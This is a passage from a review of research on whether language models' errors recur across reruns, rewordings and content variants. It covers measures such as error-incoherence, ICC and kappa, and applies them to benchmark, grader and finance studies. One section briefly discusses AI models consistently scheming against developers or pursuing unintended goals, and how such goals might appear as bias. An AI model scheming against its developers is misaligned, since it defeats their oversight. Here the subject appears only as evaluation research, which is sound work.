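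Difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length, since models reason longer on harder questions. But making more mistakes does not by itself raise error-incoherence. It tends to lower it, because a model that fails a question more often is less likely to answer it correctly on a rerun. The rise means that errors on short-reasoning questions are concentrated on questions the model nearly always fails in the same way, while errors on long-reasoning questions occur more on questions it sometimes gets right, or are spread over more wrong options.

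To control for differences in difficulty between questions, the researchers split each question's samples at their median length, so the longer and shorter halves contained the same questions. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence at about the same accuracy. On SWE-bench, splitting by number of actions gave the same result.

The comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning makes the answers vary. On some questions, a short argument may support only one option while a longer one can make several look plausible, in which case the pattern reflects the questions and not the models. A run may also grow long because the model's answer is already unsettled. A separate test supports the second explanation. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If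 length alone made the answers vary, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. Unusually long reasoning on a question therefore seems to be more a sign of an unsettled answer than a cause of one.

Averaging repeated answers reduces random error (variance) but not systematic error (bias). In one experiment, o4-mini answered each GPQA question 320 times, and the probabilities it assigned to the options were averaged in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten answers removes 45% of the total error, and averaging more can never remove more than half. An agent usually can't average over repeated attempts when its actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

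### Model size, and the dispute over the measure

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of model size by comparing Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, grouped by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Total error fell with size in every group. Error-incoherence also fell on the easiest questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest, where bias fell faster than variance as models grew. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also trended upwards in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

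The paper also cites two other results in which greater intelligence went with more incoherence, but neither involves repeating a prompt. One is the optimisation task in the last row of the table, with models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The other is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, with some respondents ranking by intelligence and others by coherence. The coherence question asked how well a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour, not whether its errors repeat. The mixed results from language models are therefore the paper's only evidence about reruns. In a summary revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the link between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

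Critics also objected to the word "incoherence". A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score 0 and look perfectly coherent. Bias is just as hard to interpret. A model that always picks the same wrong option on a chemistry question probably doesn't know the chemistry, and nothing suggests that it is pursuing an unintended goal. This objection is convincing for GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench, which measure ability. The safety questions come closer to measuring goals, but they measure what a model reports about itself. The revised summary uses the narrower phrase "error incoherence" and acknowledges that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits its use on hidden or open-ended goals.

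Another criticism is that a share doesn't measure the amount of error. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, but it is far more reliable than almost any current model. The high score also doesn't show whether the system's rare consistent errors are harmless. Hägele and colleagues chose a share to separate the kind of error from its frequency. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would be in a much better position, because no unintended goal would persist from one run to the next. On this view, consistent scheming against developers would show up as bias. Sohl-Dickstein also argued that trends measured in existing models are a better guide to future ones than thought experiments.

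The reply is a sound defence of the definition, but a forecast about harm also depends on the absolute size of the bias and on what the consistent errors do. Tests of science knowledge measure neither for a system with harmful aims. The experiments are more informative about whether wrong answers recur, and their best-supported finding on that question is the association with reasoning length.

### Short answers fail more consistently

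Models that must answer immediately often repeat the same error when given the same prompt again. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that accept images can follow a line. Each picture shows a single spiral with eight coloured dots on it, and the model must list the colours in order from the starting point, without explaining its answer. They used 100 pictures at each of three densities, with the spiral wound more tightly at each step, and showed each model every picture three times. People got at least 98.6% right at every density, while GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% on the loosest spirals to 20.3% on the tightest.

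Hong and colleagues compared repeated runs of six models on the same pictures and concluded that the failures are largely systematic. Cohen's kappa, which here measures how well runs agreed on which pictures the model got right or wrong, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across the models. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 41.7% and 74.3% of the time. Two random sequences would almost never match, because eight colours can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

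Their kappa values pool all three densities, which makes them higher than they would be for pictures of equal difficulty. Even if a model's failures were completely random within each density, its runs would all tend to fail more on tight spirals than on loose ones, and this would raise kappa. The published accuracies are enough to calculate how much of the kappa comes from this difference in difficulty and how much remains without it.

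| Model | Reported kappa | Kappa from density alone | Kappa within a density | Same wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 56.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 41.7% |

The adjusted values support the conclusion for most of the models but weaken it for Kimi-K3, whose failures depend only moderately on the particular picture. A plausible cause of the repeated sequences is that, on the tightest spirals, five of the six models often jumped from the correct turn to a neighbouring one. Two runs that jump at the same dot have a good chance of listing the remaining colours in the same order. Still, between a quarter and more than half of the joint failures produced different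 sequences, so a model that reliably fails a picture may make different mistakes from run to run.

Repeated judgments of text show a similar level of agreement. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* used seven open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether responses to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged 250 items with three prompts, ten times per prompt at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where possible. On the 150 items from a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the ICC within the correct and incorrect groups ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

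Ratings that correlate this strongly add little to one another. If N ratings of an item have an ICC of ρ, the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten ratings therefore provide as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were least correlated on the standard prompt, doubling the number of runs would raise this figure only from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of runs would raise it above 1.99. Error bars calculated as if the ten ratings were independent are typically 2.7 times too narrow. The ICC had no apparent relation to model size. The models' own ratings of each item's difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variance, and usually much less.

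### Unanimous answers can be unanimously wrong

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that stay the same when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks its most probable next word, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. Requiring all 15 to match is strict, since a wrong answer that recurs 95% of the time passes only 46% of the time, but the low temperature makes matches more likely.

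They applied the rule to nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much less common, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors. This agrees with the finding that errors on easy MMLU questions become more consistent with model size. Part of the trend could come from the test itself. If larger models put more probability on their preferred answer, right or wrong, more of their errors will match 15 times out of 15 at a fixed temperature.

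A faulty answer key could also produce such errors, but it would tend to affect several models in the same way. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, so most of these errors seem specific to the model.

Self-consistent errors defeat any method that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. One common detector draws several answers to the same prompt and flags those that vary in meaning. Tan and colleagues measured how often it ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The detector scored 82% to 92% on inconsistent errors but 36% to 54% on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than chance because right answers sometimes vary in meaning, while self-consistent errors never do. A small classifier that uses the model's internal activations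 did better, and adding a second model's activations usually improved it further.

Researchers often estimate a grader's error rate from repeated ratings alone, assuming that the ratings of an item are independent once its true label is fixed. Under that assumption, an error-prone grader would be very unlikely to give ten identical ratings, so identical ratings lead to a low estimated error rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* compared such estimates with human labels in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The method underestimated the total error rate in all 42, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted responses never contained the true value.

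The paper's alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives every item its own acceptance rate, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on the ICC, so the grader can be wrong nearly every time on some items. On the balanced benchmark, this model raised the coverage of the same intervals from 0% to 90%. It can't identify a grader that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones unless some items have human labels. In simulations with an ICC of 0.75 or more, it underestimated the error rate considerably.

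### Why long reasoning and short answers may differ

The disagreement between these studies is smaller than it looks, because they use different scales. An ICC or kappa describes how far correctness depends on the item, while error-incoherence describes what happens after a failure. For right-or-wrong outcomes with an overall error rate e, they are related by

chance that a failed run fails again = e + ICC × (1 − e)

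With an error rate of 10%, 94% of failures recur on a rerun if the ICC is 0.93, and 55% recur if it is 0.50. On questions with two possible answers, the simpler version of error-incoherence is one minus the chance that a failure recurs, so it is 0.45 when the ICC is 0.50. A grader whose ten ratings give less information than two independent ratings can therefore still have nearly half of its error in the variance term. By the same formula, between 73% and 99% of failures on the spirals would recur, depending on the model.

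A real difference probably remains between one-word answers and long solutions. In a one-word answer, randomness enters at only a few points, and a model that strongly favours one word will repeat it. A long solution contains thousands of random choices, and an early slip can change the steps that follow. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a slip that the model doesn't correct, 63% of runs will contain at least one, and the slips will occur at different steps in different runs. Hägele and colleagues similarly suggest that variance builds up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it, but they did not test this mechanism.

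Reasoning can also remove errors that would otherwise repeat. When Hong and colleagues turned on reasoning, GPT-5.4 gained 55.5 points on the tightest spirals, although most other models gained little. If reasoning fixes the errors a model makes every time and adds occasional new ones, the model's errors will become less consistent even as its accuracy improves.

Length can't be the whole explanation, however. Larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent in most models, and the two graders that reasoned by default had ICCs in the same range as the others. The studies also used different models, tasks and temperatures, and on GPQA and MMLU the worked examples changed too. The study of graders used three prompts but calculated the ICC separately for each, so a judgment that went wrong under only one prompt would still count as a repeated error.

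Most failures on short answers will probably recur when the same prompt is run again, and failures will probably recur less often when a model reasons at length. A direct test of the effect of reasoning would run one model on the same items at the same temperature, with reasoning on and off, and count the failures on each item.

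## Experiments that reword an item and keep its meaning

Rewording an item shows whether a model fails on the problem itself or only on one wording of it, which rerunning a single prompt cannot show.

### Human and machine paraphrases

Srikanth and colleagues built ParaNLU, an early test of this kind, from 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems in four existing datasets. In one dataset, the model picks the sentence that better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end. In the other three, it decides whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. Crowdworkers rewrote those sentences and left the rest of each problem unchanged. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase, and 7,782 passed, or about eight per problem.

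RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on each task, was the most accurate model on three of the four datasets. It got 78% to 88% of the paraphrases right, depending on the dataset. Its paraphrastic consistency, the chance that it gets two wordings of an item both right or both wrong, was 0.86 to 0.92. Even a model that failed at random would reach 0.66 to 0.79 at the same accuracy. After rescaling for accuracy, 37% to 45% of the variance in RoBERTa's correctness is within families of paraphrases. All of that variance comes from the wording, because RoBERTa picks a label directly instead of sampling words and so always gives the same answer to the same input.

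The researchers weighted these figures to represent a typical test set, because they had chosen problems evenly across RoBERTa's confidence levels. In the unweighted sample, which has many more problems that were difficult for RoBERTa, consistency was only 0.70 to 0.76.

One possible cause of the inconsistency is that the model relied on telltale words in the original sentence that were missing from the paraphrases. To test this, the researchers trained another model on the new sentence without the rest of the problem. If that model guessed the answer correctly, the sentence probably contained such a cue. RoBERTa's consistency was 0.87 to 0.91 on those problems and 0.84 to 0.94 on the rest, so such cues don't explain most of the inconsistency.

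Srikanth and colleagues also used two language models to generate paraphrases and kept the 7,295 that passed the same manual check. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases than on the human-written ones. The machine-written paraphrases stayed closer to the original in vocabulary and sentence structure. The two language models were given only the sentence to be changed, while the crowdworkers saw the whole problem and could restate it more freely.

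This matters because nearly all later studies use machine-written paraphrases, and many also discard any version that a second model doesn't classify as equivalent to the original. Srikanth and colleagues tried an automatic equivalence check and found that it rejected many valid rewordings. Current tests therefore probably understate how much a model's answers depend on the way people phrase things. However, some of the human paraphrases added small details, so part of the extra inconsistency may come from changed content. Undetected mistakes in machine-written paraphrases also make models look less consistent than they are.

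### Accuracy on all wordings, the average wording and any wording

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. Each model answered every wording once, always choosing the most probable next word. The table gives some of their results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

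| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Right on all wordings | Average over wordings | Right on any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 7.6% | 17.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
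| LLaMA-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 13.1% | 29.6% | 51.0% |

The original score is within four points of the average in every row. The difference between "any" and "all" is the share of questions that a model got right in some wordings but not in others, and it ranges from 23% to 38%. This difference grows with the number of wordings, even for the same model. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly will get all of five wordings right 59% of the time, but all of nine only 39% of the time. Figures from studies that use different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable.

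Faghih and colleagues also report how often a model's answers to different wordings of a question were a mix of right, wrong and not attempted. This measure can be misleading for weak models. Qwen-3 1.7B had mixed results on 47% of SimpleQA questions, but it got only 2.4% of the questions right in at least one wording. Almost all of its changes were between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

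Faulty paraphrases explain some of the instability of strong models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wordings and 89.7% on average over all wordings, but 93.6% when the researchers took the majority result for each question. Most of the lost points therefore came from isolated wordings, which is what a few bad paraphrases would produce. Adding a GPT-5 check of the paraphrases raised agreement between the automatic checks and human annotators from 92.4% to about 97.7%. With this check, the share of questions on which a model's original result differed from its majority result fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for LLaMA-3 8B. Bad paraphrases may account for a third to a half of the apparent instability of the two stronger models, although the stricter check may also have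 removed some valid but unusual wordings.

Faghih and colleagues interpret a right answer on any wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it, so they asked seven models to write paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven gave more right answers. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so its extra right answers look more like the result of extra guessing than of recovered knowledge.

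### Consistent models that are wrong

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. On average, models chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

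The models ranked in nearly the same order on the original and reworded benchmarks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. A single wording is therefore usually enough to rank a wide range of models, although it doesn't show whether a given answer would stay the same if the item were reworded.

Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical mixtures of the wordings, and only one scored lower. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the published questions. More models dropped on older benchmarks, as memorisation would predict, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Imperfect paraphrases could also have caused the drop. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment naturally, which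 could have altered the items in HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how an unfinished passage continues.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Six of the small models had almost identical results on each benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. This would happen if each of them always chose the same option number, which would also make them perfectly consistent and could explain the negative correlation.

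The wording of the options can matter as much as the wording of the question. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained English models on a set of documents and Spanish models on a machine translation of the same documents. They used a common scoring method that counts the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. On a set of science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart scored 66.3%. When the two models wrote their own answers instead, both scored about 33%, which suggests that the gap came from the phrasing of the options rather than a difference in knowledge.

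Janeiro and colleagues then gave every option several paraphrases and scored each option by its most probable paraphrase. The gaps between models trained on the same material shrank to less than one point. Treating all the options alike is important, because the accuracy of the smallest models rose by about eight points when only the right option had extra phrasings and fell by about 12 when only the wrong options had them. Part of both effects is automatic, because an option with six phrasings has six chances to get the highest score.

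### Changes that cancel out in the average

An average can stay the same because nothing changed, or because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, separated these possibilities by putting about 21,000 characters of irrelevant, made-up words in front of each question and leaving the question itself unchanged. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it. The 20 runs with added text used ten different texts twice each, so no single text could change a question's success rate by more than ten points.

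They measured the change in success rate on each question and averaged the changes in two ways. Gains and losses cancel in the ordinary average. The other average, which they call instability, ignores the direction of the change. If the success rate rises by 40 points on five questions out of 100, falls by 40 points on another five, and stays the same on the rest, the average change is 0 and the instability is 4 points. They also measured the average drop in success rate on the tenth of questions where it fell most.

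The last two measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because any two sets of 20 runs differ somewhat by chance. The researchers estimated this chance difference by resampling from the runs without added text, and subtracted it. The table shows some of the corrected results, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Average change | Instability | Drop on the worst-affected tenth |
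|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20 without reasoning, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

Adding irrelevant text barely changed Grok's average, but it lowered the model's success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions by more than 21 points. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the added text did no harm.

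The questions that changed were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Noise in the 20-run estimates could hide a weak correlation, but not a strong one. Questions that three other models judged ambiguous were no more likely to change than the rest. The best predictor was whether the model already gave a mixture of right and wrong answers without the added text. When it did, its success rate was somewhat more likely to move, in either direction. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop on the worst-affected tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

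### Comparing an effect with ordinary rewording

If a model is this sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter, a different answer after an edit doesn't show that the edited detail caused the difference. Researchers who study bias often change a patient's gender in a medical question and count how many answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with 919 questions from a medical exam, and 14.9% of the answers changed. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased a sentence in each question, 14.1% of the answers changed. The gap between the two rates is well within chance.

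They applied the same comparison to an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style affected language models' medical decisions. The study used 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. There were four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding expressive language such as exclamations. With two versions of Llama 3.1, there were 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

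The first baseline was the model's own randomness, which Yang and colleagues measured by running each prompt ten times. The edit changed the answers more than a rerun did in 14 of the 24 combinations. The second baseline was a paraphrase that changed about as much of the text as the edit did, because rewriting more of the text changes more answers. On one of the three questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text to 14% when it altered 60%. Of the 14 effects that exceeded a rerun's, 12 were not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

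In the main analysis, which used five measures, only five of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of rewording. Those five tests all involved expressive language and the smaller model.

The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of the smaller model's answers changed, as did 96% of the larger model's. But a null result does not show that gender has no effect. With only 100 descriptions, the test could miss a modest effect. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning also makes the baseline too high, which can hide an effect.

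Counting changed answers can also miss a small but consistent shift in one direction. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. For one model, swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the person to a woman reliably lowered the probability the model gave to "professor". Paraphrasing tends to move answers in both directions, so a consistent shift in one direction is evidence of a specific effect even when few answers change.

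A test with only a few variants needs the same comparison. If a model passes the original but fails a version with a different name or setting, the failure may come from the rewording that accompanied the new detail rather than from the detail itself.

### Repeated errors on finance questions

The studies above mostly measure how often answers change. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) examined wrong answers that do not change. They took 200 questions from each of four finance datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme and the Chartered Market Technician exam. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables, without answer options.

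They changed the questions in up to ten ways and made three variants for each:

- paraphrasing the question
- translating it into Spanish, French or German
- shuffling the answer options
- relabelling the options, for example from A, B, C to X, Y, Z
- rewording the wrong options
- swapping conditions whose order doesn't matter
- adding true background information
- adding irrelevant text
- negating the question, which changes the correct answer
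- repeating the question with different instructions for reasoning

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions, and other models wrote and checked the variants. The experiment used six combinations of tested model, writer and checker. Each of the 23,170 observations is one question with one kind of change in one combination, and it covers four answers, one to the original and three to the variants. The researchers scored each observation's consistency from 0 to 1 and called it consistent if the score was at least 0.8.

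| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Of the 2,014 errors, 60% were consistent, and 77.7% of those were cases of answer collapse, with the same wrong answer every time. The researchers conclude that a system that accepts consistent answers will keep most of its errors, even with a stricter threshold.

Consistent observations made up 90% of the total, so if consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have been consistent, rather than 60%. Errors were almost six times as common among inconsistent observations as among consistent ones. Consistency was therefore related to correctness in these data, but most errors were still consistent because there were so many more consistent answers.

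The 77.7% figure for answer collapse can be explained by the scoring, without assuming that a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. For four multiple-choice answers, the score is 1 if all four agree and 0.59 if three agree, with no possible value in between. A score of at least 0.8 therefore means that all four answers were identical. The three multiple-choice datasets produced 942 consistent errors, which is also the total number of answer collapses, so the 77.7% is the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions. The results also barely changed as the researchers raised the threshold from 0.6 to 1, because every threshold in that range selects the same multiple-choice observations.

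With so few options, partly random answers can also match. If a model picks one wrong option 80% of the time and has already picked it once, it has a 51% chance of picking it again on all three variants.

On FinQA, 83% of the errors were consistent, compared with 48% to 60% on the exams. A shortage of options can't explain the FinQA results, because the answer can be any number. The models may have misread the tables in the same way each time. A wrong answer key, or one in a different format from the models' answers, would produce the same pattern.

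Some of the ten changes are also weak tests of whether an error depends on wording. Relabelling the options doesn't change the question's wording, so it does nothing to correct a model's misunderstanding of the question. Only 165 of the 1,213 consistent errors came from paraphrased questions. Paraphrasing did not expose noticeably more errors than repeating the question with different reasoning instructions. Consistent errors made up 6.4% of Claude's observations and 5.3% of GPT-5.5's on paraphrased questions, compared with 5.0% and 4.9% when only the reasoning instructions changed.

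The number of observations also overstates the amount of evidence. The observations cover only 800 questions, each appearing about 29 times on average. About 42 questions that the models failed every time would be enough to produce all 1,213 consistent errors. The study's significance tests treat the observations as independent, which makes the results look far more certain than they are.

### Errors that two models share

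Zhang, Gondara and Novikova then compared the two models' 4,264 shared observations. If the models' errors had been independent, both would have been consistently wrong on about 45 of them. Both were consistently wrong on 159, or 3.54 times as many. The researchers conclude that combining models does not solve the problem of consistent errors.

The ratio of 3.54 compares consistent shared errors with an expected count of 45 that includes all shared errors, consistent or not. The models shared 282 errors of any kind, or 6.3 times the expected number. If their error rates were similar, each model was wrong on about 64% of the observations that the other got wrong.

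Differences in difficulty between questions could produce much of that overlap. If both models always answered the same 80% of questions correctly and guessed by coin flip on the other 20%, they would both miss the same question five times as often as if their errors were independent, even though they shared no false beliefs.

Guessing is a poor explanation for the 159 consistent errors, however. A model that guesses between two options gives the wrong one four times in a row only about 6% of the time. Two such models would both do so on 0.4% of the questions they guess, which would give about three shared consistent errors in this comparison. Most of the 159 must have come from something that pushed both models towards a wrong answer every time, such as a common misconception, a misleading question or a mistake in the answer key. The researchers relied on the published exam answers and did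 not report rereading the questions that both models failed. About 30 questions could also account for all 159 errors, because the 4,264 observations include repeats of at most 800 questions.

This overlap contrasts with the results on irrelevant text, where different models changed their answers on different questions. The two findings are compatible because whether a model changes its answer to a question may depend on details of that model, while a stable wrong answer is more likely to come from the question itself or from training data that both models share.

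A second model can still help reveal consistent errors. If these errors were as common in this comparison as in the whole study, each model made about 220, and the two shared 159. At least a quarter of each model's consistent errors would then be detectable because the other model was right or gave varying answers.

### When agreement is evidence of correctness

Agreement across wordings supports an answer only if right answers stay the same when the question is reworded more often than wrong ones do. In the finance study, 92.5% of right answers were consistent, compared with 60.2% of wrong ones. Consistency therefore raised the probability that an answer was right only slightly, from 91.3% to 94.2%, while inconsistency lowered it much more, to 66.3%.

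The model's starting accuracy also matters. If a model were right only half the time and the same two rates held, a consistent answer would have a 61% chance of being right and an inconsistent one a 16% chance. So on a hard test, a large share of answers can be wrong even when agreement is high, as with the self-consistent errors that models repeat on a single prompt.

Agreement among a model's wrong answers is more informative when many different wrong answers are possible and the variants change whatever might have caused the error. If the model may have misread a phrase, a free restatement by a person who understands the problem is a better test than a new set of option labels. If the model may have a false belief about the subject, rewording is unlikely to help, because every version of the question depends on the same belief. If the model may favor one position in the list, the variants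 need to reorder the options.

Agreement alone doesn't show whether consistent answers are correct, so Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small sample against known answers before relying on consistency in a new field. At the error rate they found, 100 consistent answers would contain about six mistakes on average. Raising the agreement threshold would not remove the mistakes on multiple-choice questions, because those answers were already unanimous.

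## Experiments that keep the task and change its content

If a model miscounts the objects in a picture however the question is phrased, it may have trouble with counting in general or only with that picture. Rewording the question can't distinguish the two because the content stays the same, so researchers keep the task and change its content. The main studies of this kind seem to disagree. In one, failing one version of a task does little to predict failure on the others, while in another it makes a second failure up to ten times more likely.

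### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests, each with one version of every problem. Across 25 models, changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was near the top of the range of scores on the 50 tests, perhaps because the models had seen those problems in training.

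Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much the scores varied across the 50 tests. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But a model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a difference of about 18 points, so at that accuracy the reported ranges are no wider than chance would produce. A range narrower than that suggests that the same problems fail in every test, because only problems whose result changes between versions can change the score. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, which re-evaluated 20 open models on the benchmark, argues that many of the reported drops are also statistically weak.

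To find out whether failures repeat, researchers need the results for each version of each task, because a score for the whole test doesn't show which problems the model failed.

### Failures that stay with one prompt

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026, provides those results. It covers 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with six runs of each prompt in 136 families of four prompts. The main score is the share of families in which a model gets all of 16 runs right, four for each prompt. It ranges from 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Every model had at least a 98.5% chance of getting one or more of the 16 runs right, so nearly every family was within its reach.

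The family score shows whether a model's failures on related prompts tend to occur together. If the failures were independent, the score would be the fourth power of the chance that the model gets all four runs of one prompt right. If the model always passed or failed whole families, the score would equal that chance. The table compares these two limits with the actual scores of six models. The last column, calculated from the published success rates, gives the chance that, after one run of a prompt fails, three more runs all fail.

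| Model | Single runs right | Family score if prompts are unrelated | Actual family score | Family score if whole families pass or fail | Three more failures on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 93.8% | 68% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 61.1% | 68.9% | 88.4% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 87.8% | 66% |
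| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 44.6% | 56.8% | 81.7% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 7.7% | 18.6% | 52.6% | 52% |

The actual scores are much closer to the lower limit, exceeding it by only 1.9 to 7.8 points among the top 12 models. Kelly and colleagues report a within-family ICC of 0.09 to 0.20. If that figure applies to single runs, a model that fails one prompt will fail a run of another prompt in the same family about 11% to 27% of the time. Reruns of the same prompt are far more predictable. After one of the top 12 models fails a prompt, three more runs of it all fail between 57% and 94% of the time.

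These errors are therefore often systematic across repeated runs of the same prompt but nearly random across changes in content. This fits the earlier finding that about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs.

Kelly and colleagues offer another result as evidence that failures don't spread through a family. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it failed on only one prompt in 61% to 85% of cases. But these models fail rarely, so if their failures were unrelated, they would fall on a single prompt in roughly 80% to 96% of such families. The observed figures are mostly lower, which suggests a weak link between the prompts in a family rather than none.

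The kinds of mistake help explain why a model can fail one prompt every time and pass the other three. Claude Fable 5.2, acting as a judge, attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading an image. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped, and these cases came from just 53 prompts. On the same counting task, a model may succeed when keys lie apart but fail when they overlap in a hanging bunch. The judge's labels are approximate, though a second model assigned the same cause 84% of the time.

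### The effect of more reasoning

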